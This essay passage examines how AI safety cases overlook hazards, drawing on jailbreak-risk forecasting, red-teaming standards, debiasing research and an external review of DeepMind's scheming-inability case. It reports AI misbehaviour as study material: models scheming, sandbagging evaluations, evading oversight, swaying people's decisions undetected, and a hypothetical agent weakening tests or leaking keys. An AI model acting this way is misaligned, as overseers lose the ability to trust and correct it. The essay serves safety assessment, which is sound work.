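For example, suppose testers write 1,000 hidden instructions for the coding agent. The most effective works once in 10⁴ attempts, and the tenth most effective works once in 10⁶. The tenth-best of 1,000 indicates roughly how good the best of 100 would be, so a tenfold increase in instructions cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase should cut it to about 2.67, and another to about 1.78. The best of 10,000 instructions should therefore work about once in 460 attempts. An attacker with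 100,000 instructions should have one that works about once in 60 attempts, even if none of the testers' 1,000 worked during testing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast the worst query in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the tests of worst-query risk, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is still a large error for many decisions. The coding agent's listed risk is 40% of its limit, so an underestimate by a factor of 2.5 could change the outcome.

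Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% refer to the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was under two percentage points.

Underestimating risk is worse for safety than overestimating it, because it gives developers what Jones and colleagues call a "false sense of security". Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries.

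Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas popular models handle billions a day. Above all, somebody has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. The method can therefore improve the estimate for a hazard listed in the coding agent's table, but it can't estimate the risk from unlisted hazards.

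### Red-teaming since 2024

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether red-teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater makes people feel safer without making them safer. Expectations have risen since then. Under the EU's code, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about. Testing teams need relevant expertise, which might mean three years' work in the field. Developers must test their safeguards under attack and, in most cases, give independent evaluators free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

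These commitments affect who searches and how hard they search, but they do less to change what testers look for, because most of the required tests concern risks the developer has already identified. Automation has a similar limit. Jones and colleagues could produce 100,000 queries for each substance because a model wrote them, but all the queries for a substance came from the same instruction. A person with a different idea might find an attack that the model would never write.

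Defences that hold up against a fixed list of attacks have often done worse against attackers who study them and adapt. After fixing the weaknesses that let six of the 2,000 planted instructions work, the coding agent's owners would therefore learn little by running the same 2,000 again. They would learn more by asking new testers to study the fixes and try to get past them.

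## Questions that make assessors think about missing hazards

Assessors often have to judge a hazard list they did not write, for a system they cannot test. Psychologists have tried several questions that could prompt them to think about what is missing. The mock lawsuits give some reason for optimism, since a single question about the other side greatly reduced the students' bias towards the side they had read.

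Some of the experiments counted how many problems people named, and others recorded how confident people felt. A few compared confidence with accuracy to measure calibration. Well-calibrated people are right, for example, about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. A safety review needs good calibration because a question that makes everyone less confident helps overconfident assessors but leaves the others less sure than they should be.

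### Adding to the list before judging it

Russo and Kolzow concluded that people give missing causes too little weight because those causes don't come to mind. Russo and Laurette Dubé-Rioux, who studied the same error in managers in 1988, also attributed it to availability. If they are right, an obvious remedy is to have people think of some missing causes before they judge. Assessors of the coding agent could be asked to write down hazards missing from the table before they estimate the total risk. An assessor who writes "the engineers have stopped reading changes closely" can at least give that hazard some weight.

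Deciding how many hazards to ask for is harder. Asking for a long list could reassure an assessor, because people who struggle to think of more causes can take that difficulty as a sign that few are left. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes this effect.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found a large effect of this kind. In one experiment, 79 students read an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most also read who had won, and some of these had to list two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated the chance they would have given the winner if they had not known the outcome.

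Students who did not know the outcome gave each side about a 48% chance. Those who knew it and listed no thoughts gave the winner 58%, which is the usual effect of hindsight. Those who listed two thoughts gave the winner 54%. Those asked for ten came up with nearly nine each, found the task hard, and gave the winner 68%. The harder a student found the task, the more inevitable the outcome seemed, with a correlation of 0.78.

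In the other experiment, students estimated the chance that the losing side could have won. Their average estimate was 45% after listing two thoughts and 24% after trying to list ten. Students who listed two thoughts did not differ reliably from students who listed none, so the experiment is stronger evidence against asking for ten than for asking for two. The task concerned a past war that the students probably knew little about. Specialists may be less affected, since they rely less on ease of recall.

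A warning might help the rest. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe an earlier experiment in which people recalled examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who had to recall 12 examples usually rated themselves less assertive than those who recalled six. The result reversed when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on distracting music. An assessor's form could include a warning that unlisted hazards are hard to think of however many there are, so that the assessor does not take the difficulty as a sign that few are missing. These studies did not test such a warning with hazard lists, but it would be accurate and easy to add.

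### Listing what one does not know

An assessor can also notice a gap without being able to name a hazard. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) asked people to write down "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would help them choose the right answer to a question. Their example question was which of four cars had the largest engine. Someone might write that they didn't know whether one was a saloon or an off-roader.

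They tested this on 254 students in Los Angeles, who answered eight general-knowledge questions with four options each and stated how sure they were of each answer. A second group had to give two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected, and a third received no prompt. They measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| What students wrote before stating their confidence | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
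|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Two reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Two things they did not know | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

Thinking about unknowns made the students less confident. Thinking about rejected answers did not change their confidence but seems to have led some of them to switch to the right answer. This difference matters to an assessor because the right answer to a trivia question is among the options, where a second look may reveal it, but a second look at the coding agent's four rows will not reveal a missing hazard.

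In another study, 250 adults from an online panel answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten with one. Overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8 among those prompted to list unknowns, and from 4.5 to 3.4 among those prompted to consider alternatives. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the prompted questions always came second. The difference between the two prompts could be due to chance.

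On subjects where people tended to be overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It made almost no difference on subjects where they were already well calibrated or too cautious, such as the fuel economy of cars. If this difference holds up, the question lowers confidence mainly where it is too high, but the evidence for the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

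Another study by Walters and colleagues helps to explain the effect. They asked 134 students to list their reasons for feeling more or less sure of an answer, then rate how far each reason concerned something known or unknown. Most students wrote mainly about what they knew. Those who wrote more about unknowns were less overconfident. How much students wrote about unknowns predicted their confidence much better than how strongly their reasons favoured the chosen answer. But students who already felt unsure may have written more about unknowns for that reason, so the experiments with prompts are more convincing.

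Assessors can't apply the size of the effect in the trivia studies directly to safety cases. An assessor who accepts the coding agent's listed risk of 0.4% is 99.6% sure that a year will pass without a serious incident. If that confidence fell by five percentage points, as confidence did in the studies, the estimated risk would rise to 5.4%. The studies support lowering confidence, but an assessor needs some other basis for deciding by how much.

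Whether a question helps also depends on what the assessor already knows. Walters and colleagues distinguish unknowns that a person would recognise if prompted from those the person would first have to learn about. Their example is an intelligence analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 invasion. An analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium can be reminded to ask whether Iraq had any, but no prompt will make someone who has never heard of enrichment think of it.

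A prompt could probably have brought out Anthropic's filter gap, at least from staff who knew that contractors talked to the models. They could have written "I don't know whether the filters run on the contractors' platforms" without suspecting that anything was wrong. An outside reviewer who had never heard of those platforms could have written only something vaguer, such as "I don't know who else has access". Walters and colleagues do not know whether specific or general unknowns improve calibration more.

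### Imagining that the system has already failed

The premortem is a well-known technique for finding faults in a plan. The psychologist Gary Klein described it for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a briefing on the plan, the leader tells the team that the project "has failed spectacularly". Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that seem impolitic, and the group then collects the answers. Team members therefore explain a failure they assume has already happened, instead of suggesting what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique.

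Klein claimed that treating a future event as if it had already happened makes people 30% better at correctly explaining it. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that they found people produced about 30% more reasons when they treated an event as certain to have happened. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the study does not show that people identified the correct ones.

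Other studies measured confidence. Collins reports that Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu in 2010, under five conditions. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop in a study of 53 students and a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, others imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group.

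Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, so a premortem should lower confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. Neither study compared people's confidence with how the plans turned out, so neither shows whether premortems improve calibration.

The drop in confidence may not last, either. The students in the lockdown study went on to propose solutions, and confidence then rose most in the premortem group. Similarly, an assessor in a safety review might imagine that the coding agent weakened a test, see the company add a row with a countermeasure, and feel that the exercise has dealt with what was missing. That feeling is justified for the new row but not for hazards the assessor did not imagine.

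Better evidence that a premortem finds overlooked hazards comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also summarises. The 101 participants, all experienced programme managers and engineers, worked in about 20 teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges scored the risks independently of the teams' own opinions. The premortem teams named more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting severe risks that had gone unnoticed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

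That last measure is unusually close to the problem of hazard lists, because the judges knew what the original planners had missed. But the comparison was between teams, and some of a premortem's value is social. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting revealed in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. He had already thought of the problem and needed only permission to mention it. An assessor working alone gets no such benefit. Keysor and colleagues found no difference between individuals and groups in a second experiment, but they measured confidence, and a sample of 43 students could easily have missed a real difference.

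Some field evidence also comes from EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites. It reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the technique had greatly improved the project teams' ability to identify risks. EFCOG already favoured the method, but its review does show that engineers on hazardous projects find the exercise practical.

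People with a stake in the result may use a premortem to excuse themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them blame the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. It did not make them more likely to take steps to improve their results.

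The engineers who wrote the coding agent's safety case might similarly imagine a brilliant attacker or a faulty model from the supplier. They would be less likely to imagine that they had simply stopped checking the agent's changes. An assessor from outside the team has less reason to protect anyone, and the instruction can require at least one cause within the company's control.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, news of a premortem may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and participants may use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They therefore ran theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. Secrecy may encourage candour, but a safety case is supposed to give others something to criticise. If an assessor thinks of a serious missing hazard and nobody records it, the next assessor has to think of it again.

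### Considering the opposite

Telling assessors to be fair, or reminding them that no list is complete, may help less than giving them a more specific instruction. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence on social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be "as fair and unbiased as possible". Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias. The experiments had 150 participants in total, and neither dealt with probabilities of rare accidents.

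In 1980, Asher Koriat and colleagues introduced a version for general-knowledge questions, in which people list reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. The original results were promising, but Sieck (2007) notes that later researchers had difficulty replicating them. Considering alternatives produced more correct answers in one of the two trivia studies by Walters and colleagues, but not in the other.

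The technique is particularly weak at finding omissions. An assessor who asks "why might the coding agent be unsafe?" will probably look for the answer in the four rows, and may conclude that the tests of hidden instructions were too easy. That is useful to know, but it doesn't add a missing hazard to the list. The instruction has to rule out answers that come from the existing rows: "Suppose all four rows are correct and the agent is still too dangerous. What would explain that?"

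Considering the opposite is better suited to checking the evidence for a listed hazard, where it can expose probative blindness. The planted instructions worked in six of the company's trials. If the company would have dismissed the trials as unrealistic had the instructions worked in 200, the good result should not reassure anyone.

Naming a specific missing hazard may also persuade other people better. Walters and colleagues suggest that a concrete alternative is more compelling than telling people that they lack information. A company can easily ignore a reviewer who says that the list is probably incomplete, but it will find it harder to ignore one who says "the agent copied a key into a file you published".

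### A separate figure for everything else

None of these questions gives the assessor a number for *u*, the risk from unlisted hazards. Adding a catch-all row to the table would not be enough on its own, because the students with pruned fault trees had such a category and still assigned it far too little probability. The assessor also needs a starting figure that doesn't depend on how many omissions come to mind.

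Assessors can use past hazard lists to estimate how much risk a new list leaves out. Benjamin and colleagues studied such lists for spacecraft. If the coding agent's list were as incomplete as the one for the Shuttle before Challenger, the agent's total risk would be about 2.0%. The same calculation gives about 4.0% using the early Soviet rockets, 1.2% using Atlas and 0.4% using Delta. Only the Delta figure is under the limit. An assessor who thinks the agent resembles Delta more than the others could be right, but would have to say why, and "I can't think of anything missing" would not be a good enough reason.

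A company's own record would be more relevant than that of rockets. Suppose it has had ten incidents with earlier automated tools, most of them minor, and four followed pathways that were not on its lists at the time. Taken at face value, the lists covered 60% of incidents, which would put the coding agent's total risk at about 0.67%. But with only ten incidents, the true share that follow unlisted pathways could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at the 95% confidence level, so the total risk could be from about 0.46% to 1.5%. Serious incidents may also follow unlisted pathways more or less often than minor ones do.

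The argument for starting from past lists is based on the history of engineering, not on experiments with assessors. Assessors might adjust too far from the starting figure or dismiss the record as irrelevant to a new system. But a reader who disagreed could see that they had done so, which the reader could not do if the assessors had chosen a figure by intuition.

The same problem affects expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting probability estimates from specialists. The results cover unlisted hazards only if the specialists are asked about them. If ten specialists each estimate the four risks in the coding agent's table, the company gets 40 estimates but learns nothing about *u*. Averaging the estimates reduces the effect of individual mistakes about the listed hazards, but the average would look like an estimate of the total risk while covering only part of it. An elicitation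 on AI risk that takes experts through named pathways therefore needs a separate question about how much of the total risk those pathways account for. The organisers should report the answers alongside the total for the named pathways, without combining them, because experts who agree closely about a listed pathway may disagree by a factor of ten about the remaining risk.

### Asking the same thing on differently divided forms

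How a form divides up the possibilities also affects the answer, because people tend to move towards giving each option an equal share. One response is to ask the question in several ways and average the answers, but the average will still be too high if every form raises the answer. In the earlier example, the assessor believes the risk is 1% but gives 2% weight to an equal split. The three forms produced answers of about 2.0%, 2.6% and 1.4%, which average 2.0%, twice what the assessor believes.

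The differences between the answers contain more information than the average. Let *p* be the assessor's own belief, *w* the weight on an equal split, and *k* the share that an equal split would give to harmful outcomes. The answer is then

*a* = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *k*.

On the form with only "incident" and "no incident", *k* is 50% and the answer is 1.98%. On the form with one harmful option and four safe ones, *k* is 20% and the answer is 1.38%. Hence

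*w* = (1.98% − 1.38%) / (50% − 20%) = 2%,

*p* = (1.98% − 0.02 × 50%) / 0.98 = 1%,

which recovers the assessor's belief. In practice the weight may change from form to form, and anyone who fills in both on the same afternoon will remember the first answer. The calculation also recovers only what the assessor believes. If the assessor has forgotten about over-reliance by engineers, so has *p*'s owner on every version of the form. Dividing the question differently is therefore a useful check on a number, but a poor way to find missing hazards.

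### A form for the coding agent

The table below is a short form for assessing the coding agent, based on the better-supported questions. The assessor first reads a description of the agent, its permissions and its users, without the company's hazard table, so that its four rows do not influence which hazards the assessor looks for.

| Step | What the assessor does | What the evidence comes from |
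|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagine that a year has passed and the agent has caused an incident costing over a million dollars. Write down three ways it happened, at least one of them within the company's control. | Plans for a lockdown, a security breach and a torpedo |
| 2 | Read the hazard table and mark which of the three it omits. Do not treat difficulty in finding omissions as a sign that the list is complete. | Judgments about a past war and about one's own behaviour |
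| 3 | Write down two things you do not know that would change your estimate of the risk. | General-knowledge questions |
| 4 | Take the row that reassures you most. Would you have trusted the same test if the result had been bad? | Views on social issues and impressions of personality |
| 5 | Starting from how past lists have performed, give a low, a middle and a high figure for the share of total risk that the table covers. Divide the listed risk by each and average the results. | The record of rockets and other engineered systems |

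All of this evidence comes from outside AI. Step 3 has the best support, because the researchers measured calibration. There is good evidence that step 1 helps people name more and better risks, but not that it improves their final estimates. The warning in step 2 and the arithmetic in step 5 are inferences from research on other tasks.

Suppose an assessor writes in step 1 that the engineers stopped reading the agent's changes, that the agent weakened a test, and that an attacker hid instructions in a web page. The table omits the first two. In step 3, the assessor writes "I don't know how many bad changes the engineers would catch today" and "I don't know whether anyone scans the files the company publishes". In step 5, the assessor considers it equally likely that the table covers 20%, 50% or 80% of the total risk. The total risk would then be 2.0%, 0.8% or 0.5%, which averages 1.1%, so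 the agent narrowly fails.

The company could answer the questions from step 3 by slipping some faulty changes into the engineers' queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch nearly all of them, and the assessor's figure of 20% rested mainly on the fear that engineers no longer catch such changes, the assessor can drop that figure. The average of the other two totals is 0.65%, so the agent passes. More trials with planted instructions would not have had this effect, because they concern only a hazard that was already in the table.

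The experiments tested these questions one at a time, and asking five in a row might make an assessor too cautious. A company could check by having assessors fill in the form for older systems without telling them how those systems turned out. If they rejected most of the systems that ran safely for years, the starting figures in step 5 would be too pessimistic for that kind of system, and the company could adjust them before using the form on a new agent.

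## Review procedures that look for what a safety case omits

An assessor working alone can find only the omissions they know enough to notice. A company can find more by choosing who reviews a safety case, what the reviewers read first and what they try to prove. The most detailed public example is an outside review, completed in April 2026, of a Google DeepMind safety case.

### DeepMind's argument from inability

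DeepMind's safety case, published in 2025, deals with scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that the model, used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The evidence concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the best humans, to get past oversight. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of what it is and where it is running to act on. Showing that the model lacks either ability would therefore be enough to rule out severe harm under this argument. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model did not have what it would need.

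The coding agent's safety case addresses hazards one by one, but DeepMind's argument is meant to cover every pathway at once. If all severe harm requires these two abilities, nobody needs a complete list of pathways. But one overlooked pathway that requires neither ability would invalidate the argument.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six looked for such exceptions. Each member spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set the threshold at a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands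 of casualties.

### Pathways and counterexamples

The reviewers brainstormed pathways of their own and worked out four in detail.

| Pathway | Does the model need stealth? | Does it need situational awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems that it helps to build, and a later model exploits the weakness | Generally not | Probably |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand or check its work | No | No |
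| A misaligned model causes harm directly, helped by the software around it | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed |
| An employee mistakenly gives the model too much access or information | No, though it would help | No, though it would help |

In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that accidentally has powerful credentials and an open internet connection. The configuration error in Anthropic's security tests suggests this scenario is realistic, although the resulting incidents were far from catastrophic.

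These pathways count against DeepMind's top claim as written. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The pathways count less against a narrower claim about scheming, since DeepMind could reply that some of them, such as an employee's mistake, don't involve scheming.

DeepMind required such a high level of stealth on the grounds that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost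 over $460 million.

Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of it. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. Both events were accidents, and employers may be better at stopping sabotage than accidents. Still, a saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update and called it a mistake.

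### Counter-cases and the weight of the tests

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.

In one counter-case, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's use of situational awareness tests. Nine of the eleven tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers judged that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. The model might also have done badly on purpose, a possibility DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out.

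Another objection concerns the safety case's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who checks the model's work or who can stop the model. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

The remaining counter-case is that tests of a model can't support a deployment decision by themselves. They don't show that the company will deploy the version it tested, protect the testing software from the model, or keep up its oversight under commercial pressure.

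The reviewers then judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
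| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The bottom row is weak partly because of what the tests leave out. For example, most took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up as a model stores notes from earlier work. The two reviewers found the grading valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the grades themselves directly useful.

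### Why reviewers should list pathways first

The reviewers recommend that outsiders analyse the pathways themselves before comparing their analysis with the developer's, because someone who starts with the developer's list is likely to look for pathways similar to those already on it. They also recommend that each reviewer work alone before the group meets and judge the remaining risk before seeing the developer's estimate. Anyone who knows that the coding agent's owners estimated it at 0.4% will find it hard to ignore that figure.

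An independent list also allows a capture-recapture estimate, whereas a list written after reading the developer's would overlap with it too much.

The team did not fully follow this advice, because all six members had read the safety case, including DeepMind's three kinds of sabotage, before they brainstormed pathways as a group. The review therefore doesn't test whether listing pathways before reading the safety case works better. The argument for doing so rests on the fault-tree experiments, in which people tended to think of the branches they had been shown.

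The review also had no comparison group. Many of its main concerns had already come up when the members first read the safety case individually, and four significant points from that reading were never developed. One was that a model's ability to scheme might be partial instead of all or nothing. Six people with a week's training and a day to read might have found most of the same problems. Bloomfield also helped create the method the team used, so the team's praise for it is not independent.

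It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which a research paper could reasonably fail to meet. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a published safety case, but the reviewers did not measure whether anyone at DeepMind was overconfident or became less so.

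### Confidence from removing doubts

The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe its three stages in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The writers build a logically sound argument, they and others search for defeaters and try to resolve them, and somebody then decides whether any remaining doubts are acceptable.

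Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as "it leaked one last week" contradicts the claim that the coding agent does not leak keys. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as in "the log scanner was off for a month". An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, as in "clean logs prove little, because the logs don't cover published files".

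Assurance 2.0 also requires each step of the argument to have a side-claim that justifies it. For the step from the four rows to the top claim, the coding agent's owners would have to state that unlisted hazards add less than 0.6%. If a reviewer raises a defeater against that side-claim, the top claim counts as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater.

A related approach, eliminative argumentation, bases confidence entirely on removing doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the early 2010s. If people have identified ten reasons to doubt a claim and removed nine, they write its standing as 9|10. Evidence that removes no doubt adds no confidence, which helps correct for the effect of sheer volume of evidence. For example, another 45,000 clean trial tasks would not remove the doubt that engineers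 have stopped reading the agent's changes.

But the second number counts only doubts that somebody has raised. A safety case with a score of 20|20 can look complete even though nobody has asked about published files. The list of defeaters then creates the same false impression as the list of hazards. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters includes an entry for "unknown unknowns", where reviewers check whether developers have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. A team can truthfully check off this entry without changing its estimate of the risk.

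One remedy is to keep a standing defeater (a reason the safety argument might fail) on the list, stating that unlisted hazards could put the total risk over the limit. Answering the other defeaters would not remove it. Reviewers would need evidence about how complete the list is, such as a second team's list or the record of how complete earlier lists proved to be.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should only restore confidence to its earlier level or raise it higher. That probably depends on what removed it. Suppose a reviewer objects that testers had only two days to look for hidden instructions, and the company repeats the test over two months with the same result. Confidence in that row of the hazard list should end up higher than before, because the company has new evidence. But confidence in the whole list might reasonably fall, because an outsider had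 to point out an obvious weakness.

They also identify a problem with accepting remaining doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each doubt, but nobody can assess a hazard they can't describe. Developers may promise to watch for new hazards after deployment, but they would then face the same doubt about whether their monitoring would recognise one. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever the cause.

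They propose finding defeaters by having developers argue for safety while challengers, first inside the company and then outside it, try to break the argument. They expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out, as those of opposing lawyers do. They cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' different mindset. Opposing motives help more when one side knows something the other would rather not discuss than when neither side has imagined the hazard.

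### Ranking doubts and reporting confidence

A review can produce more defeaters than a company has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that might force a major redesign of the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort).

Here "probability" is the chance that the defeater is correct, "impact" is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the defeater were refuted, and "effort" is the work needed to find out whether it is correct, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the weights *w*. In their example, a defeater with a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6 scores 1.38 when all the weights are 1. Another, with values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, scores 0.85, so the team can investigate it later.

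This order suits omissions fairly well. The doubt "The company drew up the list before the agent could browse the web" threatens the step to the top claim, so it comes before any doubt about a single test. Within the scored group, though, the formula ranks doubts higher when they take less effort to investigate, and a missing hazard may take a lot of effort.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a top claim. For a seven-element fragment of a safety case, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each element to reach 95% overall. When they assigned the elements invented but plausible confidence levels of 60% to 90%, multiplying them gave about 17%, and a more cautious method gave zero. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for measuring how far to trust it.

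Even when used as a comparison, the calculation can give a higher result when the list omits something. Suppose the coding agent's owners are 99% confident in each of their four rows and 90% confident that the list is complete enough. Multiplying these gives 86%. If they delete a row and change nothing else, the result rises to 87%. The calculation works only if they lower their confidence in completeness whenever they shorten the list.

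Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because stating the chance of safety may encourage people to take more risk. The evaluator could add a signed judgment stating what evidence would disprove the claim. Adding an estimate of how much of the total risk the list covers to the diagram would also help, since an executive could otherwise mistake strong evidence about four hazards for strong evidence about all hazards.

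### Checking that someone understands the case

These procedures assume that the people who approve a safety case understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this assumption is becoming less safe. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now that people work under time pressure and AI can generate the documents, a safety case may be coherent even though nobody fully understands it.

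They propose that each decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a short safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. The decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the decision, its framing, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters.

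That record could expose an omission, as listing unknowns can for an assessor, but managers can list only the gaps they notice. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants to use a coding agent, and on a book-length argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's draft

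AI reviewers can read far more of a company's records than outsiders usually see. Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the report's section on misalignment.

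Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

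Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report anyway, so the review did more to inform readers than to improve the argument.

Claude checked the draft against what Anthropic already knew. Jurkovic and colleagues could not do this for the same section because they saw only the report. A reviewer with access to the code might also find faults like the one that turned off the weapons filters, but only if someone asks it to look for them.

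Claude opened the review by disclosing a conflict of interest, because it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it. If the assessed models had hidden goals, the reviewer might share them, and even a well-meaning reviewer could share the models' blind spots. A model from another developer would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to trust it with confidential records.

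Using many copies of one model doesn't solve this problem either. In a 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each of eight published defeaters was correct. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, so the method is consistent, but this doesn't show that its estimates are right. The same panel had been better calibrated than a human forecasting community on 100 questions with known answers. However, it was asked only to assess the defeaters it was given, not to find missing ones.

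### Planting omissions to test reviewers

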